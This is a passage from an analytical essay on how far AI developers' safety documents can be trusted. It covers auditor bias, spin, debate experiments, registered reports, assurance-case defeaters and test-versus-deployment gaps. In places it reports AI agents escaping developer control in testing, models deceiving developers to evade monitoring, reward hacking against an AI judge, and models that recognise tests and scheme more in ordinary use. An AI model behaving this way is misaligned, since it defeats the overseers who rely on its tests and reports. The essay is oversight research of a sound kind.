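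The theories predict only a tendency, and Edelman did not think symbolic structures were always empty. Someone hired to run an equal-opportunity office may start pushing for real change, and a safety team that has to write a yearly framework might do the same. An enforcer that knows the subject also makes symbolic compliance harder. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta's office is expanding its own AI expertise. Nobody has yet measured whether SB 53 has changed how developers test their models.

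### What outsiders can see and what takes an insider

Outsiders can find out online that a document, or part of one, is missing, as the Midas Project and Wright's students did. Neither this kind of check nor the checklist audits described earlier, which work the same way, can show whether a document is honest.

Recognizing a misleading document usually requires private information. Bonta's complaint says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number the company gave the attorney general's office after an investigation began. Even an official with subpoenas had trouble getting such information. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

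SB 53's reporting rules might not have revealed these episodes. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injures nobody may meet neither definition. OpenAI was using the experimental models internally, so any assessment of their catastrophic risk would have gone to the state in confidence.

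SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The employee may report this to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but this section of the act does not mention journalists. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

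SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaints about the narrowing. The definition is less harmful than it sounds when documents are misleading, because the employees who ran a test are the most likely to know that a system card left it out, and they are probably covered. Other employees can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law. A contractor who ran the same test has no protection under SB 53, which is a gap if developers hire outsiders for their evaluations.

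Whistleblowing also depends on somebody noticing that a statement is wrong. It suits cases where a manager suppresses a result over a tester's objections, but if the whole team shares the motivated reasoning, nobody will see anything to report. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may not be able to tell which company's documents to doubt.

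## Experiments on paid assessors and on persuaded readers

Experiments can show what the same author would have written with a different interest in the result, because researchers can give two similar groups the same facts and change only who pays them or how the facts are presented. Audits, lawsuits and insider accounts cannot show this. Most of the relevant experiments come from pollution control, courtrooms, accounting and medicine. More recently, AI researchers have tested what happens when models argue for or against an answer in front of a judge.

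### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. Auditors need qualifications and a licence, may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose the licence for a false report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The required measurements would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study. Despite the rules, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

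Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator for two years to test a different system. They randomly chose 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for new rules and kept the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could not shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning, at the same places in the factory. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

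The colleges also visited some of the factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories above the legal limit for airborne dust, while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose numbers that would not attract attention.

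Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported compliance 18 points less often at the factories under the new rules, so the gap did not shrink simply because better auditors had joined the new system.

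Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this, and the difference falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the heaviest polluters made nearly all the cuts. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. So honest reports probably changed what factories did only where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

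The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and some parts would probably not work alone. For example, an auditor who received more money but faced no checks could take it without reporting more honestly, and a factory that could still choose its auditor would look for one with a reputation for leniency. The evidence on the accuracy bonus, which came a year later, is better. Reported pollution under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so something else that changed then could have contributed to the rise.

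AI developers choose their outside evaluators much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors, and the repeat reading is probably the part of the reform that would transfer best. A second team could rerun a random sample of a developer's tests on the same version of the model, without the developer knowing in advance which ones. If the second team made its own effort to draw out the model's abilities, this would catch careless work and weak elicitation as well as made-up results. But the improvement would probably be smaller than in Gujarat, where auditors were making up numbers, which AI developers rarely seem to do. A second team also cannot measure whether catastrophic risk is "very low".

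Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI, because few organisations can competently test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing much the same work in the first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as in financial auditing, and AI auditors would need that time too. They also warn that the people doing the repeat readings might eventually collude with the auditors, a risk the two-year experiment was too short to test.

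### Experts who believe their own biased judgements

Assessors who have to make a judgement can favour a client without knowing it, unlike a pollution auditor who invents a reading. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts. They offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day training workshop in return for paid consulting work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. In the experiment, 108 experts reviewed the same case files. The researchers led some to believe the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had.

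Each expert scored the same four sex offenders on two standard measures of risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than those who thought they were working for the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* adds that the bias was much larger on the measure that left more to the expert's judgement. Murrie told Pacific Standard, in *Bias in the Court*, that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun".

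This is fairly strong evidence about AI evaluation, because the participants were qualified, had real case records and thought the work was genuine. It also suggests that bias will be greatest where assessors have the most discretion. The panel that rated Claude Mythos 5.1's help with biological weapons had much more discretion than someone marking a multiple-choice test, and so did the employees who estimated whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. However, courtroom experts expect to face an opposing expert, which may make them more partisan than an evaluator who has no opponent.

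Accountants show a similar but smaller effect. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at a large American firm five difficult cases in which the accounting rules allowed more than one answer. Nine later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that they had been hired by the company whose accounts they were checking, and the rest that they had been hired by an outside investor. The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The client was imaginary, so it had no real business to offer. The participants also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias".

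Moore and colleagues then tested whether such people believe what they report. They recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers and put them in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated the price of a company. After giving a public opinion, each adviser wrote a private estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

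The advisers exaggerated even in private, when they had nothing to gain by it. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, a gap about as wide as the one between their public recommendations. Advisers had already seen their clients' valuations, which may have influenced them, but the gap remained when the researchers allowed for this. Many advisers admitted that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

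Whether an adviser earned a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or the chance of future business made no clear difference. But the experiment had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, so it could have missed a substantial effect. In another experiment with 112 people, all the advisers earned a flat fee, and the private estimates still differed by about $5 million. Advisers who never met their clients seemed less biased than those who did, but that difference could have been due to chance.

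These results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where payment for accuracy probably helped. The most likely explanation is that payment can motivate auditors to take a measurement or report it honestly, but cannot make them notice their own biases. If so, paying AI evaluators from a neutral fund would improve the accuracy of the scores in a safety document more than the judgements about what the scores mean.

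Participants in these experiments had very little at stake and did not have to work with the client again. An AI company's safety team has salaries, shares and years of friendship at stake, which should make its bias worse. But professional evaluators have reputations to protect, and the advisers in the experiment did not. Reputation restrains evaluators less when nobody can check their judgement later. A bad estimate of a company's value may become obvious when somebody sells the company, but an estimate that catastrophe is very unlikely could be badly wrong for years without anyone noticing.

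### Clinicians and spin

Readers with enough expertise might be able to correct for an author's bias. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested this in medicine in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They took abstracts from cancer trials that had found no statistically significant benefit on their main measure. All the abstracts had "spin", which made the treatment sound better than the results justified. The researchers wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin and hid the names of the treatments.

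In one example, the original abstract of a breast-cancer drug trial concluded that the drug was "at least as effective" as the comparison treatment and "slightly" favoured by the results. The rewritten version concluded that it was "not more effective" and added figures for deaths and for how long the treatment worked before it failed. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Caught in the Web of Words* that the researchers kept each new version within 25 words of the old one, so length could not explain any difference in how readers responded.

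Boutron and colleagues gave 150 clinicians an abstract with spin and another 150 an abstract without it, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the averages as 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.07 to 1.35 points. The clinicians all had experience of writing up trials, running them or reviewing grant applications. Those who read the abstract with spin also rated the trial as less rigorous, so they may have sensed that something was wrong and still formed a better opinion of the treatment.

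Patients and their carers seem to be easier to sway than clinicians. Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"* tested them with news stories about drug studies and found differences of 1.7 to 2.3 points. The comparison is rough because the clinicians read abstracts, not news stories. But most people who hear about a system card do so through a news story or a social media post, so their judgements may be closer to the patients' than to the clinicians'.

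Many readers will also ask a language model to summarise a system card. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the cancer abstracts and found that spin influenced every model more than it had influenced the clinicians. Some models were good at spotting spin when asked to look for it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts. But even the models that spotted it well rated a treatment more favourably when the abstract had spin. When the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, the spin remained. The right instructions could reduce the effect, and current models may do better than these, which date from 2023 and 2024. A reader who wants a summary of a safety document should probably ask the model separately whether the document's conclusions go beyond its evidence.

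Telling readers about an author's interest may not help much. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, Buffel du Vaure and Boutron found no evidence that naming a study's funder or its authors' conflicts of interest had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in its conclusions. Readers of a system card already know who wrote it, so a further declaration of interest is even less likely to change their minds.

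The abstracts in the spin trial usually gave clinicians enough figures to see that the main result was not significant, whereas someone reading an AI system card may have no way of knowing that a test is missing. The trial may therefore understate how far a skilled author can mislead expert readers of a system card. However, a reader with a whole report and several days has more chance to find problems than a clinician with a single abstract.

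### Hearing one advocate or two

Readers might also judge a document better if they could read an opponent's reply, as the economic theory of competing advocates predicts under certain conditions. AI researchers have tested this because they expect future models to do work that people cannot check unaided. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two models argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model judges between them. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. A reader of a developer's safety report is in much the same position as the consultancy judge, but usually cannot ask questions.

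The best-known early result is favourable to debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The AI models arguing for the answers could read and quote the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single consultant and 60% with no help. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. Selecting for more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate after a debate and less accurate after hearing a single consultant.

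Advisers who face no opponent seem to mislead mainly by hiding evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human judges in a 2023 experiment made many of their mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who can see the same story can quote the missing passage.

But the comparison put consultancy at a disadvantage, because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, called consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. They used AI judges on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic, and found that debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only where the judge could not see the source text. It made little or no difference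 on the other tasks.

Developers choose their own conclusions, so a more relevant test lets the consultant choose which answer to argue for. In that test, Kenton and colleagues found that the judge was equally likely to believe the consultant whether that answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge believed a right answer slightly less often and a wrong answer much less often, which is probably a good tradeoff for a document about catastrophic risk.

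AI safety documents also resemble the hidden story more than the mathematics problem, because most of the evidence stays inside the company. This is encouraging for debate, but both debaters had read the whole story, and software checked their quotations. Outside critics of a system card rarely have either advantage.

Later experiments have tested judges who already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many people hold strong views. Human judges who heard a debate reached 70.1% accuracy, and AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that judges significantly favoured the second speaker when the debaters spoke in turn, and that models were more persuasive when they argued for something they already believed. The order effect could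 matter for published reviews, because the critic normally speaks after the developer, but readers who stop after the press coverage will not see the critic's reply.

The largest recent experiment with people supports debate less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and asked them about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

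Much of the contrast arises because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that size, a final gap of nine points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Even after the debate, people did not do much better than guessing. Each debater wrote no more than 100 words per turn, which may be too little to teach anyone an unfamiliar subject.

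Reading a debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could have been chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer that used a weaker model to judge arguments about a stronger one could therefore get worse judgements than if the weaker model had heard no arguments.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. When they combined people's separate verdicts by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. In panels made up of copies of one AI model, judges tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This suggests that a company or regulator with several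 reviewers should collect their written verdicts before they meet, and should choose reviewers who do not all think alike.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why the results vary so much. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, could agree or object, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Because the critic was free to agree, this setup is more like a published review than a debate with assigned sides is. The critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two.

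In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to prove that these conditions explain the difference, but they plausibly do. Where the critic helped, it did so mainly by reducing how often the judge accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

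If this carries over to people, one competent review published beside a safety document could achieve most of what a long exchange would. But Elasky and colleagues used problems where the judge could see the whole solution and a computer could determine who was right. A reader who sees METR call a claim poorly supported often cannot check the objection and has to decide whom to trust.

Authors and reviewers also deal with each other repeatedly, which most of these experiments leave out. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to including it. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The judge never changed, so the model gradually learned which answers the judge would accept. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and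 then fell. When the researchers trained a critic alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 77.3%.

A safety team that publishes a report every few months and sees which passages attract complaints could learn in the same way, though much more slowly. It might end up writing reports that satisfy its usual reviewer without the model becoming any safer. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a team naturally reuses arguments that were well received and drops the rest.

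Critics can exploit a judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit each critique to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic without room to explain a real mistake. A human reader could make the same error as the judge when faced with a long list of complaints about a system card. Grading each complaint by importance, as METR's list does, offers some protection.

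### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

None of these experiments asked people or models to review a safety argument with deliberately planted flaws. The spin trial used real documents written to persuade, but each was a paragraph long and concerned the benefits of a drug. The experiments on critics used problems in code and logic that were chosen to be checkable. These experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence of how well reviewers would do with a full safety case.

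A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could take a real safety case and introduce faults like those that critics have found in published documents. They might remove a failed test, loosen a threshold without saying so, or describe a survey in which the company followed up only the unwelcome answers. Some reviewers would read the altered document alone, and others would read it with a critique by someone who wanted the opposite verdict. Another group would read the unaltered document to show how often reviewers object when no fault has been planted, since a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted fault. The researchers could score the reviews immediately because they would know which faults they had planted, whereas nobody can quickly find out whether a real estimate of catastrophic risk was correct.

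Finding enough reviewers would be difficult. Suppose reviewers notice a particular flaw half the time when they read alone and 70% of the time when they also have a critique. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 93 reviewers in each group, and there may not be that many people with the right experience and a free week. Fewer would be needed if each reviewer read several documents. Language models could read thousands, but they responded to debate so differently from people that their results could not replace a test on human reviewers.

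Planted flaws might also be easier to find than natural ones. Participants would suspect a flaw and read more carefully than usual. Researchers can only remove a test that somebody ran, so they would learn little about whether reviewers notice the tests that a developer never ran.

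## Document designs that separate evidence from argument

Even if reviewers catch planted flaws, they are working on a document already written to persuade. Several groups of researchers propose instead to change how authors write such documents, so that misleading ones are harder to produce or easier to recognise. Their proposals come from psychology, engineering and auditing, and each takes some choice away from the person who wants a particular verdict. There seems to be no controlled trial of any of these proposals on AI safety documents, so the case for them rests on evidence from other fields and on reasoning about how they would work.

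### Fixing the test and the rule in advance

Psychologists had a similar problem with research papers. Journals preferred results that supported the author's hypothesis, so researchers reported only the analyses that worked or rewrote the hypothesis to fit the data. In 2013 a few journals began to offer an alternative called the registered report, and more than 300 now do, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025).

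*The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes a publishing format in which the author submits the research question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Reviewers criticise the plan and the author revises it. If the editor approves the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. After the author carries out the study and submits the complete paper, reviewers check that the author kept to the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions, but they may not reopen the argument about methods. The author can add unplanned analyses if they are clearly labelled as unplanned.

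Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think less biased reporting plausibly explains part of the difference. But researchers weren't randomly assigned to the two formats. Chambers and Tzavella point out that registered reports may encourage researchers to test riskier hypotheses by guaranteeing publication, and may attract people who were already careful. The 52-percentage-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much bias the format removes.

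An older comparison avoids part of this difficulty. From 1976 to 1992 the *European Journal of Parapsychology* published both registered reports and ordinary papers on experiments that tested for powers such as extrasensory perception. If no such powers exist, about 5% of honest tests should still come out statistically significant by chance. Wiseman and colleagues (2019), in *Registered reports*, found that 8.4% of the tests in the registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% in the other papers. Only the first figure is compatible with chance. Riskier hypotheses can hardly explain this difference if nearly all the hypotheses were false, but the researchers who chose registered reports may still have been more careful.

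Other evidence for registered reports is also observational. In one study, 353 scientists rated registered reports as more rigorous than comparable papers. But one of the study's leaders, quoted in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, described the method as "short of conducting a randomized trial". *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of studies in psychology, found the evidence limited.

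Registering a plan achieves much less if nobody enforces it. *A manifesto for reproducible science* (2017) cites a study in which only 13% of clinical trials published outcomes completely consistent with what they had registered. In a set of psychology experiments with public plans, about 70% of the published reports left out at least one outcome measure, and the missing measures were much more likely to have given negative results.

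An AI developer could adopt the same procedure. Before finishing a model, it would send an outside reviewer its planned tests, its elicitation methods and the results that would count as failure. The reviewer would criticise the plan, approve a final version and publish it alongside the results. The developer could no longer quietly drop a failed test or move a threshold after seeing the score. It also could not follow up only the unwelcome answers to a staff survey, as Anthropic did, unless the plan allowed it. Readers would know which tests to expect, so they could treat a missing result as bad news. The reviewer's criticism probably matters more than the registration, because a developer can register a weak test as easily as a strong one.

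The comparison with journals is limited because a psychologist loses little by getting a negative result that a journal has promised to publish, but nobody can promise a developer that it may release its model however dangerous the model turns out to be. The developer will still want a pass, and advance approval removes only some of the ways to get one. For instance, the developer could try out the tests in private and register only those that an early version of the model had passed. To rule this out, the reviewer would need access to the developer's records of earlier test runs.

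Reviewing a plan also takes time, and AI models improve so quickly that a test approved in spring may be too easy by autumn. Any workable scheme must therefore allow changes to approved plans. Journals permit only minor changes to a registered report and require the editor's approval. Reviewers of AI safety plans would have to be more flexible, which would give a biased author more opportunity to change the plan in their favor.

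### Recording the doubts

Fixing the tests in advance doesn't control how an author argues from the results to a verdict. For this step, engineers have a method called eliminative argumentation, in which the author supports a claim by listing reasons it might be false and ruling them out one by one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as refuting the claim that a system is unsafe instead of confirming that it is safe.

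*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to a sample case about cyberattacks. A developer claims that it would take its model offline within a day of learning that the model was no longer safe, and offers a successful drill as evidence. A critic could attack the claim directly by showing that an earlier shutdown took three days, which is a rebutting defeater. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example by showing that the company kept poor records of the drill. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. Even a perfect drill proves little, because staff may not follow the same procedure when a shutdown would cost the company a lot of money.

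Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires the author to refute every defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk before the case is finished. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an early statement of the method, requires the completed case to include the defeaters and the answers to them. The requirement to answer every defeater would have stopped BAE from handing over the Nimrod safety case with so many hazards left open. But because any answer satisfies it, the requirement would still have allowed the Nimrod's fatal hazard to be classed as tolerable, as it was.

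Assurance 2.0 also separates what the testers measured from the more useful claim that the author draws from it. The author has to justify going from a measured claim, such as "we ran the tests and found no errors", to a useful one, such as "there are no errors". In an AI safety document, the measured claim might be that a panel of biologists gave a model a median rating of 2, and the useful claim that the model cannot replace a leading specialist. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI testing mostly lacks theories that would justify such steps.

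The author also has to show how much the evidence adds to what people already believed. One simple measure subtracts the probability of the claim before the evidence, P(C), from its probability afterwards, P(C|E):

P(C|E) − P(C)

Suppose a developer was 90% sure before a test that its model was safe, and 92% sure afterward. It could truthfully report 92% confidence after the test, but the test contributed only 2 of those percentage points. Reporting both figures would make this obvious.

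An author can still choose weak objections. Barrett and colleagues assume that developers will argue like defence lawyers, and propose three rounds of criticism to compensate. The team that wrote the case criticises it first, then experts elsewhere in the company, then outsiders, and the team revises it after each round. Barrett and colleagues expect the critics' biases to cancel out much of the developer's, which seems optimistic when the critics have much less access to the evidence. They do cite one encouraging example, in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. A participant said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

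Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering an objection should make readers more confident than they were before anyone raised it. It probably should if the objection was serious and came from a hostile expert. But an author who invents and answers 20 weak objections adds very little evidence, even if the list looks impressive.

A record of where each objection came from would help readers tell these situations apart. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short form for each objection, or defeater, to record who raised it and when, which part of the system it concerns, why it matters, how the developer dealt with it and what risk remains. In one example, the claim is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records let developers game audits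 and project false confidence. They want authors to keep both the arguments that reviewers accepted and those that reviewers rejected.

The researchers derived 16 requirements for the form from 46 papers and tried it on two systems, but have not yet tested whether it helps reviewers. Safety cases in industry can have hundreds of claims and other elements, and filling in a form for every doubt about each one could obscure the serious doubts, as happened with serious hazards in military safety cases.

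### Putting numbers on doubt

Some researchers want authors to state how confident they are in each part of an argument, so that readers can calculate how confident to be in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment of the cyberattack case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be about 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component:

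0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If they had been 95% confident in each component, their confidence in the conclusion would have been only

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

The calculation assumes that the components are independent, and an argument with several separate lines of support could be more reliable. But the calculation shows how an author can make a series of fairly safe claims and still reach a conclusion that is wrong almost a third of the time.

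Few people who work on safety cases trust such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think the numbers mean little in absolute terms and should be used only for comparisons, such as deciding which part of an argument most needs work. Figures that look more precise than they are would also help an author who wants to persuade.

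Barrett and colleagues also asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts from different fields. The copies estimated how likely each of eight objections to the cyberattack case was to hold, then could revise their estimates after receiving a summary of one another's answers. They put seven of the objections between 62% and 73%, including 66% for the objection that evaluators under pressure might bias the choice of tasks. Repeated runs gave similar results, which Barrett and colleagues consider an advantage. But copies of the same model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. On 100 past questions, the method's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site. However, those questions had definite answers, which some objections to a safety case never get.

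### Objections proposed by language models

Language models might also help by suggesting objections, called defeaters, that the author would prefer to avoid. Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who work on safety-critical aviation systems at NASA, looked for evidence that this works in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). They found 14 works on language models and assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. Six of these proposed using the models to generate defeaters. In one study, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and completely identified more than half of those that people had found.

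Graydon and Lehman were not convinced by these studies. The examples were much smaller than real safety cases, and they came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models might have been repeating what they had read. Graydon and Lehman suggested that a checklist of common defeaters might be a fairer comparison for the models than an unaided engineer. They also worried that engineers who supervise a model's output might do less of the hard thinking themselves.

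It is also difficult to tell which of a model's objections are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 defeaters that a model proposed for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the collider's protection system. Two safety experts had rated how well each defeater stated what was wrong, where the problem lay and why it mattered. On why it mattered, the experts gave the same rating to 42 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, or 56%, when chance would have produced about 57%. Across the two systems and three questions, their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to moderate.

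Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to rate defeaters, and it reproduced the experts' judgements fairly well. But they trained it on defeaters that the two experts had agreed on. Its success on those is weak evidence that it can rate the disputed ones well, and those are where reviewers most need help.

The 171 defeaters date from 2024, and current models would probably propose better ones. Claude, for example, raised useful objections to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. But even with better models, a developer that generates 1,000 objections and chooses 50 to answer can leave out the most damaging. An outsider should therefore choose which objections need an answer, or at least see the whole list. Models might eventually review complete cases too, though *LLMs as Judges* (2025) found that no earlier work on language models and assurance cases had explored automating the review.

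### Limiting the claim to what the test supports

An author who has answered many objections can still claim more than a test can show. This is a particular danger when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Anthropic that found internal signs of such recognition in about 26% of the problems in a standard programming test, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations that users agreed to share.

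Vishwarupe and colleagues, who work at Oxford, define the evaluation differential for a behaviour as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of the behaviour in conditions that resemble a test, and P_D is the rate in conditions that resemble ordinary use. An average over both kinds of condition cannot reveal the difference. Suppose one model misbehaves in every test and never in ordinary use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. With equal numbers of trials in each setting, both models average 50%, but only one of them is dangerous to its users.

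The proposed audit, called TRACE, begins with the developer's exact claim. The auditor writes down what behaviour the claim concerns, how to score it and what result would make the claim true. The auditor then prepares two versions of the same tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and asks independent raters whether they can tell the versions apart. Next, the auditor runs the same model on both versions and removes suspected clues one at a time to see which ones change its behaviour. Finally, the auditor rewrites the claim so that it states no more than the evidence supports.

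In one of the paper's examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is no more than 10%. Other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, so ED is −0.20. The estimated rate in ordinary use is then

P_D = P_T − ED = 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25

or 25%, and the developer has to withdraw its claim about ordinary use. It may still say that the model schemed in 5% of the tests. If the auditor knows there is a difference but not how large it is, the developer has to weaken its claim. A simple claim that the model was able to do something in the test survives, because one success is enough to prove it. If nobody can create a realistic version of ordinary use, the auditor classes the claim as undetermined.

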